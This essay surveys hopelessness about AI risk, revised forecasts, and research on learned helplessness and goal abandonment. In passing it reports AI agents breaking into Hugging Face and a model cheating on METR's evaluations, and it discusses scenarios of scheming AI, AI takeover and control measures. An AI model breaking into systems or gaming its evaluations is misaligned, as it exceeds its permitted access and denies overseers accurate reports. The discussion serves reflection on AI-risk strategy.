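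This list shows that people still have things to try, but not how likely any of them is to work, and some of the signs would also appear in a world heading for disaster. A reader made this point about the good behaviour of current models. That behaviour is consistent with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, in which AI systems start scheming only once they are more capable. Suppose today's models had a 90% chance of behaving well if alignment is easy and an 80% chance if it is hard. Someone who initially put the chance that alignment is easy at 50% should raise it only to 53% after seeing the models behave well.

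Public distrust also has drawbacks. The writer admitted that Americans worried mostly about power use and jobs. One reader feared that laws on those subjects would not reduce the risk of extinction and might make better laws harder to pass.

Several of these points look different after the events of 2026:

- The writer had seen no sign of AI systems pursuing goals of their own in a coherent way. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three months later. According to a commenter in *lc's Shortform*, the testing organisation METR also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any model it had measured before.
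- Extinction became a much bigger part of the public argument after Coxon resigned in September.
- Forecasts have shortened. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is AI so useful that a leading company would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than give it up. The August follow-up, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the group's dates slightly closer again.

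The three posts explain what failed but don't say what should replace it; the third promised a new plan for the following day. Other people have since made proposals. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which relies on governments, whereas the 2024 plan relied on company promises. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would let each other's auditors inspect the sites that hold their AI chips, so that each could be confident that at least 98.5% of the other's chips were under inspection. Nobody knows whether the two governments would agree to this, but it is an example of people replacing a failed plan instead of giving up.

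### A date for second thoughts

A person can also be too sure of doom because everyone around her is. As a safeguard, Valentine (2025) suggested in *Consider chilling out in 2028* that people on LessWrong should seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 still feels basically as it did in mid-2025. Valentine compared this to a stop-loss order, which an investor places in advance to sell a share automatically if it falls to a certain price.

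Valentine worried that talk of AI doom resembles a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever. Valentine's parents had lived through several doom scares, including warnings that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s. Valentine suspected that some very intelligent people carry distress from infancy, unknowingly project it onto the world and then confirm one another's fears, but was not committed to that explanation.

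Valentine also argued that alarm is useful when people can escape within minutes, as from a burning house, but that when a danger unfolds over decades, alarm exhausts everyone without making them safer. Valentine thought the community had lost the picture of a good future that attracted people in 2011, and wanted it to develop a new one. Plan A partly provides such a picture.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that 2028 was the wrong date. Most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought AGI was most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037, so its absence by 2028 would be consistent with about 80% of recorded predictions. Suppose someone puts a 10% chance on AGI arriving before 2028, 60% on it arriving between then and 2040, and 30% on it coming later or not at all. If it hasn't arrived by 2028, her estimate of the chance of AGI by 2040 should fall only from 70% to 67%. If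 she had instead put 50% on the years before 2028 and 30% on the years from then to 2040, her estimate should fall much further, from 80% to 60%.

We also can't infer much from a delay about how dangerous superintelligence will be when it arrives. One commenter said the obvious way to find out, building it and seeing whether anything terrible happens, is "like pulling the trigger to see if the gun is loaded".

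Others argued that if AGI is some years off, people should rest now and work hardest as it gets close. One reader called Valentine's proposal "exactly the wrong policy". Valentine agreed that relaxing right away would be better but hadn't thought anyone would accept it. Another reader favoured working hard now, because governments and the public are only beginning to form their views and will be harder to influence later.

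The idea about infancy annoyed people most. One commenter said it was too much like Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's name for explaining why an opponent is wrong without first showing that he is. Whether superintelligence is dangerous doesn't depend on anyone's childhood. Valentine replied that even if the danger is real, people could still exaggerate it, and asked what would reveal the exaggeration.

One reader offered a test that doesn't require waiting until 2028. If people spend far more time on exciting topics than the topics' importance justifies, emotion is probably driving their choices. For example, predicting when AGI will arrive is exciting but, in this reader's view, gets more attention than its importance to strategy warrants, while interpretability research is important but stirs few emotions. The reader had only an impression that emotion drives most people in AI safety and that a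 smaller group thinks strategically, but the test is a good one because it could also show that Valentine is wrong.

Kokotajlo's forecasts are some evidence against the Shepard tone comparison, because a forecaster who only repeated the same alarm would not have moved his dates in both directions. He commented that his expected date for AGI had moved about a year later over the previous year, and that this was a relief. His dates moved earlier again in 2026.

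Valentine conceded that the predictions were harder to test by 2028 than the proposal had assumed. A review date still protects people from holding a belief out of habit, because they commit to the review before they have excuses to avoid it. But it doesn't give anyone a reason to be more hopeful today. The world at the end of 2026 already felt quite different from mid-2025, with shorter forecasts and AI agents breaking into companies.

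Researchers would do better to decide in advance which observations should change their minds. One answer in the discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* listed some for timelines: how long a coding task AI can complete, how much it speeds up programmers, and how much money it earns. A researcher could check these every few months. They are better evidence of when powerful AI will arrive than of whether it will be safe, so she would need a separate list for safety.

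### Whether losing control means losing everything

Much of the gloom about AI rests on the assumption that people have lost once they can no longer control it. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* describes the usual story on LessWrong, in which either unaligned AI kills everyone or aligned AI brings something close to utopia. Its writer rejects such a sharp division.

In *Against Desperation*, Seru (2026) also rejects it, although she is pessimistic about control. She doesn't expect a meaningful pause, and thinks there is a good chance that within three years AI will outperform top human experts without being aligned in the way its makers want. Many people say the game is over at that point, but she replies that this treats every future outside "a small-and-shrinking probability slice" as worthless, when people and AI might live well together in some of those futures.

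She is angry about what has been done to AI models in the name of safety. In her view, researchers have treated them with hostility and gambled on forcing them to obey, which is wrong and foolish if the models will become superintelligent. She asks people to keep their promises to models and not to treat them in ways that people would find agonizing in their place.

Seru mostly implies, rather than argues, that the belief in "game over" leads to these measures, but the connection is easy to see. If only controlled futures have value, anything that makes control slightly more likely seems worth doing, however much it reduces the chance of living peacefully with AI that people don't control.

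Suppose people have a 10% chance of keeping control, and the future is good if they do. A harsh measure would raise this to 15%, but would halve the chance that AI outside human control treats people well:

| Chance that uncontrolled AI treats people well | Chance of a good future without the measure | Chance of a good future with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 15% |
| 2%, falling to 1% | 11.8% | 15.9% |
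| 20%, falling to 10% | 28% | 23.5% |

In this example, the measure does more harm than good when the chance in the first column is above about 10.5%. Seru gives no such number. Her main reason for hope is that today's models seem to want good outcomes for people in many situations, but this may not last as they become more capable. She also doesn't show that harsh treatment now would make later models hostile. The only commenter, Mitchell Porter, asked her when in training the mistreatment begins, since a language model produces gibberish at first and acquires a stable character only later.

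Her doubt about the two endings is easier to defend. Greenblatt thinks humanity would probably survive an AI takeover. The survivors could still be miserable, so this doesn't show that such futures are good, but it is a reason not to treat them all as having zero value.

Much of what Seru asks for also doesn't depend on how likely coexistence is. For example, a company can keep its word to its models while continuing to test and monitor them. Even someone who puts the chance of living well with uncontrolled AI at 2% has little reason to refuse such requests.

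## What the learned helplessness experiments found

Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and his critics is about psychology. Ladish and Pettit worry that dwelling on poor odds makes people stop trying, while Yudkowsky thinks people can accept terrible odds and keep working. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied a related idea called learned helplessness, which is that animals and people who learn that nothing they do helps will stop trying even when trying would help.

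A dog loses nothing when it stops struggling against a shock it can't stop, but it suffers needlessly if it still doesn't try once it can escape. Similarly, if Beth is right that her work can't change the outcome, the world loses nothing when she does less of it. But she may still be doing nothing when an opportunity appears, such as a government that suddenly wants advice on AI.

### Dogs that could have escaped

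Two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania, Russell Leaf and Bruce Overmier, discovered the effect by accident while studying fear in dogs. They gave the dogs a signal followed by a shock, and found that many of them then failed to learn to escape shocks somewhere else. Maier, Peterson and Schwartz (2000) recall in *From Helplessness to Hope* that the laboratory mostly saw this as a nuisance and avoided it by reversing the order of the experiment. Two other students, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, thought the effect might be more interesting than the theory behind the experiments.

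In 1967 Overmier and Seligman showed that two simple explanations didn't account for the dogs' failure to escape. Dogs that had been paralysed by a drug during the first shocks also failed to escape later, so the cause wasn't a movement they had learned during those shocks that got in the way of jumping. Nor had the dogs just got used to the shocks, because they still failed to escape when the shocks were stronger.

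This left the possibility that the dogs were reacting to their lack of control. Seligman and Maier tested this in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (1967). They strapped each of 16 dogs into a hammock with a panel on each side of the head and gave it 64 shocks, about 90 seconds apart. Eight of the dogs could stop each shock by pressing a panel. The other eight, the "yoked" dogs, received shocks of the same average length, but pressing the panels did nothing. Most of the yoked dogs stopped pressing after about 30 shocks. A third group of eight dogs received no shocks at this stage.

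A day later, each dog went into a box with two compartments and a shoulder-high barrier between them. The lights went out, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor. The dog could stop it by jumping the barrier, or avoid it by jumping early. Each dog had ten trials:

| What happened the day before | Average number of failures to escape | Dogs that failed at least nine times |
|---|---|---|
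| Shocks the dog could stop | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| No shocks | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |
| Shocks the dog could not stop | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |

The dogs that had been able to stop the shocks did about as well as those that had received none, so the shocks alone can't explain the yoked dogs' failures. Yoked dogs occasionally jumped the barrier and ended a shock, but then sat through the next one.

Seligman and Maier explained this by comparing the probability that a shock ends when a dog presses the panel with the probability that it ends when the dog doesn't. If the two are equal, pressing gives the dog no control. They thought the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did affected whether a shock ended, and expected the same in the box. Beth similarly believes that her work doesn't change how likely the outcome is.

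In a second experiment, nine dogs practised escaping in the box before they received shocks they couldn't stop. During those shocks, they pressed the useless panels more often than dogs without the practice, which suggests that early success makes animals more persistent. They later escaped normally when returned to the box.

How long the effect lasts is less clear. Overmier and Seligman found that it disappeared if they waited 48 hours before testing the dogs in the box. But when Seligman and Maier tested their six most passive dogs again after a week, five failed every trial. These dogs had already failed in the same box the day after the first shocks, and that may have prolonged the effect. This might be a reason to rest for a few days after a bad setback before trying again, but six dogs are too small a sample to base career decisions on.

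Critics argued that the shocks had used up a brain chemical that animals need for movement, and that the animals therefore moved less without having learned anything. Later experimenters therefore gave animals a task in which they had to keep still to escape. Maier and colleagues report that animals that had been through uncontrollable shocks kept moving and failed this task too. The animals failed partly because they were slow to learn what worked.

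### Students, noise and anagrams

Hiroto (1974) repeated the experiment with students, using loud noise instead of shocks. Students who had first heard noise they couldn't stop tended to sit and listen to later noise that they could have stopped by moving a lever. Students who generally attributed events to luck or other outside forces also did worse, as did those who were told that the task depended on chance. The result about instructions is probably the most relevant to people who work on AI risk, who usually become hopeless by reading arguments rather than by repeatedly experiencing events they can't control.

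Hiroto and Seligman (1975), in *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, tested whether helplessness spreads from one kind of task to another. Half of their 96 students heard 45 bursts of an unpleasant tone, and the other half looked at patterned cards. In the tone group, some students could stop the tone by pressing a button four times, some pressed in vain, and the rest just listened. In the card group, some students had to work out which feature the experimenter had chosen, such as a square border. Others had no right answer to find, because the experimenter said "correct" or "incorrect" in a fixed order whatever they guessed. The rest just looked at the cards.

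The students then tried either to stop a noise by sliding a knob or to solve 20 anagrams. All the anagrams were scrambled in the same order, as in ULATF for "fault", so anyone who noticed the pattern could solve the rest quickly.

Students who had been unable to stop the tone were worse at stopping the later noise and generally worse at anagrams. Those who had worked on the impossible card problems were also worse at stopping the noise. These results are the most interesting evidence that helplessness spreads from one kind of task to another, because a bad button-pressing habit would be unlikely to make anyone worse at anagrams.

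But the impossible card problems did not significantly affect performance on the anagrams. Hiroto and Seligman tried again with four impossible problems instead of three and found an effect. Three problems may have been too few, but trying twice also makes a false positive more likely. If each attempt has a 5% risk, two attempts together have a risk of nearly 10%. Each group also had only eight students.

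The students may not have stopped trying. Those who had faced impossible tasks said they tried as hard as everyone else, although they found the first task more frustrating. They also knew that both tasks belonged to the same experiment, so a student who had been wrongly told that they could stop a noise might reasonably have suspected another trick. Hiroto and Seligman admitted that they didn't know whether the effect extended beyond the laboratory. Silver, Wortman and Klos (1982), in *Cognitions, affect, and behavior following uncontrollable outcomes*, criticised such artificial experiments and urged psychologists to study people facing real events beyond their control.

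### How people explain failure

*Learned Helplessness*, a review of this research by Maier and Seligman (1976), described effects on motivation, learning and emotion. A policy analyst who has lost five votes on AI bills might stop calling legislators. If she does call one and changes their mind, she might put that down to luck and learn nothing from it. She might also become depressed.

This account didn't explain why some people give up on everything after a failure while others give up on one task or recover by the next day. Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978), in *Learned Helplessness in Humans*, proposed that the effect depends on how people explain what went wrong. One of their examples is a student who has done badly on the maths part of an exam, will take the verbal part an hour later, and can retake the maths in a few months.

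| Her explanation | Trouble with the verbal part? | Trouble with maths in a few months? |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not intelligent" | Yes | Yes |
| "I'm exhausted" | Yes | Not necessarily |
| "I have no talent for maths" | Not necessarily | Yes |
| "I'm fed up with maths problems" | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

All four explanations are about her, so Abramson and colleagues expect each of them to lower her self-esteem. If she blamed an unfair exam instead, she might still stop trying, but she wouldn't think less of herself. They make the same point with a father whose child has incurable leukaemia. He gives up because he believes nobody could help, whereas the student may believe that other people could pass.

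People who work on AI risk can feel hopeless about their own ability or about the problem itself. One researcher may think she isn't clever enough to help with alignment, while another thinks nobody can solve it in time. A kind mentor might help the first but would be unlikely to help the second, who needs evidence about the problem. A discouraging explanation may also be correct. A campaigner who blames his defeat on one stubborn committee chairman will probably recover faster than one who blames the whole political system, but he will plan badly if the system really is against him.

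Abramson and colleagues also distinguished the effects of lacking control from the cause of sadness. Someone who receives $1,000 a month from a trust fund, whatever she does, has no control over the money, but this doesn't make her depressed. They concluded that lack of control reduces people's effort and learning, and that expecting something bad to happen makes them sad. This idea later developed into a hopelessness theory of depression. On this view, Anna's pessimism could make her as miserable as Beth without making her passive, since she still believes that her work helps. An optimist who thinks she has no influence might be cheerful and do very little.

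The evidence for the 1978 theory was mixed. In one experiment, students who had failed a task did worse in what they thought was an unrelated study if they had been told that the task predicted college grades well than if they had been told it was just an experiment in learning. In another, experimenters gave students impossible problems and described them as getting either easier or harder. Students who failed the "easier" problems did badly on later anagrams, while those who failed the "harder" ones did better than usual. A researcher who thinks alignment is extremely hard may therefore cope better with a failed experiment than one who expected alignment to be easy.

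Abramson and colleagues admitted that they were mostly explaining old results, because few of the original experimenters had asked participants why they thought they had failed. Two studies that did influence participants' explanations found no harm to later performance, whichever explanation participants received. But these studies also found no harm among participants who received no explanation, so their tests may not have been sensitive enough to detect any.

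It also remained unclear whether it helps people to stop blaming themselves for failure. In *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure* (1976), depressed students who had failed at impossible problems did much better on anagrams if they blamed the problems instead of themselves. But Abramson and colleagues report that in the same study, students who weren't depressed did poorly whether they blamed the problems or themselves. A researcher who isn't depressed may therefore get little benefit from hearing that her project's failure wasn't her fault.

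### When failure makes people try harder

In several experiments, people did better after losing control. Camille Wortman and Jack Brehm had offered an explanation in 1975. People who expect to control something are annoyed to find that they can't, and at first they try harder to regain control, a response psychologists call reactance. If they keep failing, they stop expecting control and give up. People who never expected control have nothing to regain, so they may become passive straight away.

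In *Reactance and helplessness following exposure to unsolvable problems*, undergraduates worked on zero, one or four impossible problems and then did a different task. After one impossible problem, those who usually blamed themselves for bad events were more frustrated and hostile than those who usually blamed circumstances, and did better on the next task. After four, they felt more incompetent than the others and did worse.

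The test supports Wortman and Brehm, but Thoits's *Patterns of Coping with Controllable and Uncontrollable Events* describes the experimental evidence on the wider dispute as inconsistent. Abramson and colleagues thought that people who try harder after failure might be compensating for an earlier loss of control, or might not yet have decided that they were helpless. The experiments used different tasks and amounts of failure, so it is hard to predict whether a given setback will make people try harder or give up.

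The idea may still help explain why people react differently to bad news about AI. A campaigner who expected to pass a safety law might work harder after losing the first vote but give up after losing the tenth. Someone who never thought the law could pass might give up after the first. Experiments with one or four puzzles can't show how many defeats it takes to discourage a person who has worked for a cause for ten years.

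### What the brain learns

In 2016 Maier and Seligman said their original theory was backwards. They now think that passivity is an animal's default, unlearned response to prolonged harm, and that learning it has control stops the animal from becoming passive. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes the evidence, which comes mostly from rats.

The experiments use the same yoked design as the dog studies, except that the rats with control stop shocks to their tails by turning a wheel.

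The passivity depends on the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small group of cells in the brainstem. Uncontrollable shocks strongly activate the cells there that release serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. This activation increases fear and makes escape less likely. Rats don't become passive if experimenters block these cells, and they become passive without any shocks if experimenters activate the cells with a drug.

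The medial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, can quieten these cells. It does so when a rat has control over the shocks. Two experiments make this especially clear:

- When experimenters switched off the area in rats that could stop the shocks, the rats still learned to turn the wheel. But afterwards they were as passive as rats that had had no control.
- When experimenters activated the area in rats that couldn't stop the shocks, the rats later escaped normally.

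These results are hard to explain if passivity comes only from learning that one has no control. The rats in the second experiment had no control, yet they didn't become passive. The new theory also explains why the effect usually wears off in two or three days. The change that makes the serotonin cells oversensitive lasts only that long.

Young rats that had learned to stop shocks still resisted the effects of uncontrollable shocks eight weeks later, as adults. In another experiment, control over shocks protected rats from the effects of a social defeat a week later, even though it happened on a different floor of the building. Activating the prefrontal area without any shock gave no lasting protection, so rats seem to need control and hardship together for the protection to last.

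Much of this work comes from Maier's own laboratory, and most of it used male rats. Control over the shocks did not protect females, even though they learned to turn the wheel as well as males did. They seemed to learn it as a habit, using a different brain circuit. When experimenters gave them a drug that shifted them to the males' circuit, control protected them too. Baratta and colleagues don't know whether men and women differ in a similar way.

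Brain scans offer some support for applying the theory to people. *Anticipating control over aversive stimuli is mediated by the medial prefrontal cortex* reports that the medial prefrontal cortex is involved when healthy adults expect to control something unpleasant. *Controllability over stressor decreases responses in key threat-related brain areas* also links control to a weaker response to threat. But scans like these can't show that lacking control over AI makes anyone passive.

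The revision is about how animals react to shocks over hours and days. It is more relevant to someone who feels unable to act even though she thinks she could still help than to someone like Beth, who has reasoned her way to giving up.

### Getting some control back

Baratta and colleagues recommend giving helpless people experience of control, whereas the old theory suggested that such people need to unlearn something. They also think therapists should teach people to work out which actions lead to which results, instead of drilling habits, though they call this extrapolation from rats to therapy speculative.

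In practice, the two theories often recommend the same thing. Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968), in *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, cured helpless dogs by repeatedly forcing them to make the movement that stopped the shock. This could mean that the dogs unlearned their helplessness or that they learned for the first time that they had control. Abramson and colleagues describe an experiment in which students heard noise they couldn't stop, then solved either four or 12 ordinary problems, and afterwards escaped noise normally. In another, both succeeding at a task and remembering past successes made students less likely to blame themselves for a failure, but only succeeding at the task improved their performance. If that holds more widely, a discouraged researcher will gain more from completing something useful than from hearing a more encouraging message.

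The rats that turned the wheel could end each shock but couldn't prevent the next one, and this was enough to protect them from passivity. An AI risk researcher doesn't need control over everything either. Someone who can't decide whether a company builds superintelligence might still find a serious fault in one of its tests and get it fixed. However, rats that could stop the shocks had the same rise in stress hormones as those that couldn't, and cut down just as much on running. People whose work clearly matters can still wear themselves out.

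This advice could also encourage comfortable work, since the easiest way to experience success is to choose projects that are sure to succeed. One compromise is for a researcher to spend one day a week on a small project with visible results and the other four on the main problem. To make up for the lost day, she has to become at least 25% more productive on the other four. A researcher who can barely face her main project may easily gain that much, but one who already works well on it probably won't.

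## Hopelessness, pessimism and giving up goals in studies of people

Students in the helplessness experiments lost little by failing to stop a noise for ten minutes. AI risk workers may care about their goals for decades, so studies of patients, pupils and job seekers could be a better guide to their behaviour than those experiments.

### Expecting the worst and feeling unable to prevent it

In 1989 Lyn Abramson, Gerald Metalsky and Lauren Alloy turned the 1978 account of helplessness into the hopelessness theory of depression. They defined hopelessness as the belief that something terrible will happen, or that something badly wanted won't, together with the belief that one can't change this. Beth holds both beliefs, but Anna holds only the first.

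In the theory, hopelessness alone is enough to cause a particular kind of depression. Abramson, Alloy and colleagues (2002), in *Cognitive Vulnerability-Stress Models of Depression in a Self-Regulatory and Psychobiological Context*, list its symptoms, which include sadness, apathy, poor concentration and slowness to start things. As in 1978, they expect a student who fails a test to be at risk if she blames her intelligence. They now expect the same if she concludes that she will never get into medical school or that she is worthless. A habit of drawing gloomy conclusions does harm only when something goes wrong, so a campaigner with the habit and one without it might seem equally cheerful until they lose a vote.

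Psychologists test the theory by measuring these habits and then seeing how people react to a setback. In one study, students who usually attributed academic failures to lasting, general causes stayed gloomy longer after a low exam grade. Abramson and colleagues report similar results in children, teenagers and adults. But few studies checked whether setbacks led to depression by making people hopeless, and those gave this idea only partial support.

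The theory did worse among people with multiple sclerosis. Their situation is closer to that of AI risk workers because they face a serious threat for years and have little control over it. In *A Longitudinal Examination of the Hopelessness Theory of Depression*, Kneebone, Guerrier and colleagues (2015) surveyed more than 380 patients three times, a year apart. Patients who explained bad events pessimistically had more symptoms of depression later, but this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how depressed the patients had been at the start.

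Hopelessness also doesn't seem sufficient for depression. The forum writer nonplus expects catastrophe and doesn't expect to prevent it, but still enjoys frying onions and wants to make a serious effort.

### What the Beck scale measures

The usual measure of hopelessness is a questionnaire that the psychiatrist Aaron Beck and colleagues published in 1974. It has 20 statements about the future, which people mark true or false according to how they have felt in the past week. Each pessimistic answer scores one point. According to *Further Insights Into the Beck Hopelessness Scale (BHS)*, Beck took 11 of the statements from things psychiatric patients had said.

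Clinicians often use the scale to judge the risk of suicide. *Hope and Hopelessness* describes a ten-year study in which 10 of the 11 patients who killed themselves had scored high. Many patients who survived had also scored high, so a high score doesn't mean that a particular person is likely to die by suicide. Anyone who has suicidal thoughts should get help from a doctor or a crisis line at once, whatever they believe about AI.

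The scale is less suitable for studying how hopelessness affects work. *Spiritual Well-Being and Hopelessness Levels in Individuals Who Have Experienced Myocardial Infarction* explains that some of the scale's statements are about loss of motivation. A finding that high scorers make less effort would therefore be partly true by definition. A researcher who expects catastrophe would also agree with many of the gloomy statements, even if she slept well and worked hard.

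Psychologists also disagree about how many things the scale measures. *The General Hopelessness Scale* describes analyses that found between one and five. Some found two: a negative view of the future and a feeling of powerlessness. This distinction is close to the difference between Anna and Beth, but the total score adds the two together.

Hopelessness and depression overlap but are not the same. *Psychometric properties and measurement invariance of the Beck hopelessness scale (BHS)* reports a correlation of 0.53 between them in a representative sample of 2,450 Germans, so many people could have one without much of the other.

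### Whether hopelessness makes people worse at solving problems

Hopeless people tend to be poor at solving problems, but it is hard to tell which causes which. Priester and Clum (1993), in *The Problem-Solving Diathesis in Depression, Hopelessness, and Suicide Ideation*, asked 282 first-year students what they would do if they failed their first psychology exam. About a week later the students took the exam, and 64 of them got a D or an F. Among them, the students who had thought of few useful responses became more hopeless, with scores on Beck's 20-point scale rising from 1.7 to 3.2. Those who had thought of many stayed at 3.2.

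This suggests that poor problem solving leads to hopelessness, the reverse of what Ladish and Pettit worry about. But both groups ended at the same low score, and the students who became more hopeless had started lower.

In *Problem-Solving Deficits in Suicidal Patients*, Schotte, Cools and Payvar followed 36 hospital patients who had been thinking about suicide. As the patients became less hopeless, they also got better at solving problems. Schotte and colleagues concluded that poor problem solving may accompany hopelessness without causing it. Severe distress might cause both.

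The best evidence that hopelessness harms performance comes from German schools. In *School grades and students' emotions*, Pekrun, Marsh and colleagues (2022) used data on 3,425 pupils surveyed once a year for up to five years. They compared each pupil with that pupil's own average, so the results don't just reflect weaker pupils being more hopeless. When a pupil's hopelessness about maths was one standard deviation higher than usual, the next year's maths grade was about 0.1 standard deviations lower. Bad grades also made pupils more hopeless a year later, by 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations.

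These figures suggest that failure and hopelessness reinforce each other only very weakly. If a pupil's grade fell by one standard deviation, her hopelessness would rise by about 0.08, and that would lower her next grade by less than 0.01.

The study also can't distinguish the effect of hopelessness from that of anxiety, which predicted grades about equally well. The two were so closely correlated that Pekrun and colleagues had to analyse them separately. Trouble at home could also make a pupil hopeless one year and lower her grades the next. An earlier analysis of the same pupils, Pekrun et al. (2016), found weaker effects on a standardised maths test than on grades, so part of the effect on grades may come through homework, behaviour in class or teachers' opinions.

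Researchers have also found that hopeful students do better. *Hope into Achievement* reports correlations of 0.24 to 0.36 in several groups of students. But as *The Coping Circumplex Model* explains, psychologists often define hope as being determined to reach one's goals and planning ways to reach them. Students who do both would be expected to get good grades. Yudkowsky might score high on this kind of hope while believing that humanity is almost certainly doomed.

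### Pessimists who do well

Some people prepare for an exam by convincing themselves that it will go badly. In *Defensive pessimism* (1986), Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor argued that this can stop anxiety from becoming crippling. These defensive pessimists set low expectations even though they have usually done well in the past, then think through what could go wrong and prepare for it. Other pessimists expect the worst but stay passive, according to *Psychometric characteristics and factorial structures of the Defensive Pessimism Questionnaire*.

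In Wellesley College's *Professor Julie Norem talks with the Globe and the Globe and Mail* (2013), Norem sums up her research by saying that anxious people do better with defensive pessimism than when they try to be optimistic. In another 1986 paper, Norem and Cantor found that optimists protected their feelings after a bad result, while defensive pessimists seemed to have protected theirs beforehand by expecting it.

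So telling an anxious colleague to cheer up may be a mistake. A policy analyst who lies awake imagining hostile questions from legislators might testify better the next day because she has worked out her answers. This supports Bensinger's view that different attitudes suit different people.

Her pessimism about the hearing helps because it gives her something to do. Imagining a superintelligence killing everyone is much less useful unless she can turn it into a list of things to prevent. Defensive pessimists have also succeeded in the past, so their pessimism is unrealistic. *Understanding the role of stress, personality and coping on learning motivation* found that anxious defensive pessimists at university were as motivated as optimists, but it included only pessimists who were satisfied with their courses, because the others might have had good reason to be pessimistic. Many AI risk workers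 think they have good reason too, so they are more like the students it excluded.

Gabriele Oettingen has studied the opposite habit, pleasant daydreaming. In 1991 she and Thomas Wadden reported on 25 women in a weight-loss programme. Those who expected to succeed lost more weight, but those with the most positive daydreams about it lost less. In 2002 Oettingen and Doris Mayer found a similar pattern among university graduates looking for work. Those who expected to find a job did better, while those who often daydreamed about it sent fewer applications and received fewer offers. Oettingen's explanation is that a daydream lets people enjoy success before they have done the work.

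This is some evidence against Bovens's view that picturing what one wants helps people to pursue it, and it raises doubts about Ladish's habit of getting up in the morning by thinking about a glorious future. Ladish may still be right about himself, because the daydreamers in these studies pictured their own slim figure or new job, while he pictures a future for everyone and spends his day looking for ways to reach it. But a researcher who tries his method should check whether she gets more done afterwards, not just whether she feels better.

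How people respond to failure also depends on what they pay attention to. In 1978 Carol Diener and Carol Dweck used a questionnaire to divide schoolchildren into those who tended to give up and those who tended to persist, then gave them puzzles they could solve, followed by several they couldn't. Both groups did equally well until they began to fail. Then the children who tended to give up blamed their own ability and used worse and worse strategies. The persistent children said little about why they were failing and gave themselves instructions, such as to slow down. Most of them kept using good strategies, and some found better ones.

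A researcher whose method has failed three times could copy the second group by asking what to try next before asking what the failures mean about her. But persistence is only worthwhile if the problem can be solved or if there is nothing better to do. The children's puzzles had no solution, so a child who kept working on them for a week would have been wasting her time.

### Letting go of a goal

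Carsten Wrosch and colleagues argued that people need to be able to let go of goals they can't reach and take up new ones, as well as persist. Psychologists had long treated persistence as the healthy response to difficulty. *Individual differences in goal adjustment* describes Wrosch's view that letting go spares people repeated failure and frees their energy, and that a new goal gives life meaning.

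Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes*, combined 235 studies of how people adjust their goals. They found these average correlations:

| | Letting go of goals | Taking up new goals |
|---|---|---|
| Distress, such as stress and depression | −0.12 | −0.21 |
| Wellbeing, such as life satisfaction | −0.03 (no clear link) | 0.26 |
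| Progress towards goals | −0.13 | 0.10 (no clear link) |

People who give up goals are a little less distressed but no happier, while people who find new ones are both less distressed and happier. The correlations are small to moderate, and the largest explains only about 7% of the differences between people. Most studies used questionnaires about people's general habits and measured everything at one time, so the results may partly reflect happy people finding new goals more easily. Riddell and colleagues rate the evidence as low to moderate in quality. The pattern held up fairly well in the roughly one-third of studies that followed people over time or ran experiments.

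*Regoaling*, which is about parents of seriously ill children, describes the evidence on the benefits of new goals as mixed and mentions cases in which people with new goals were more distressed. But leaving a goal without replacing it seems worse. *Letting go or giving up?* cites research in which only people who did this reported feeling lonely and empty. A programmer who quits AI safety to travel should probably think about what goal he will pursue after the trip.

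A new goal can be related to the old one. Riddell and colleagues mention finding another route to the same larger goal and settling for a smaller version of it. MIRI found another route when it turned from technical research to advocacy. Worley settled for a smaller version, giving up the ambition to be the one who averts the danger but still writing to elected representatives.

Many researchers in this field think it is bad for people to give up a goal only partly. Someone might stop believing in her project but keep working on it, or resign but still stay up late reading about AI. Either way, she keeps much of the strain and does little good.

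Riddell and colleagues found no clear evidence that people give up goals because they feel powerless. The average correlation between giving up goals and things that make people feel powerless was 0.09, and the true value could easily be zero or negative. The correlation with specific feedback that a goal was unsuitable was much stronger, at 0.45, though this came from only three estimates. A researcher may therefore be more likely to give up after a mentor tells her that her project can't work than after reading that humanity is doomed.

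*You have to let go sometimes* describes an experiment in which optimistic people who felt in control gave up on unsolvable anagrams sooner than others did, provided they had another task to turn to. This is some evidence against the fear that hope will keep researchers working on hopeless projects. Oettingen developed an exercise called mental contrasting, in which people picture what they want and then the main obstacle to it. Riddell and colleagues found that people who did such exercises were more likely to take up new goals, with a correlation of 0.30.

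These studies mostly test whether giving up a goal is good for the person who does it. When a man gives up on running a marathon, hardly anyone else is worse off. If Anna gives up, she may sleep better, but by her own estimate everyone else will face a slightly higher risk of dying. The research gives her a reason to expect some relief, but it doesn't settle whether she ought to leave.

### Whether gloomy people see more clearly

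Letting go of a goal makes most sense when it really is out of reach, and Beth might claim that her despair helps her see that it is. This idea comes from a well-known 1979 study in which Alloy and Abramson asked students to choose whether to press a button, showed them whether a green light came on, and had them estimate how much control they had over it. Depressed students were more accurate than the others, who sometimes thought they controlled the light when they didn't. This became known as depressive realism, and Progress Focused's *Does depressive realism exist?* (2022) notes that many people found it consoling.

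Dev, Moore and colleagues repeated the work with better measures of accuracy in *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (2022). They found no link between depressive symptoms and bias in judging control, according to Bownds's *Sadder but Wiser?* (2022). One of the original researchers objected that they had repeated only the second of the four 1979 experiments, which had the weakest results. She added that the popular version of the idea was too broad, and that depressed people are more accurate only under certain conditions.

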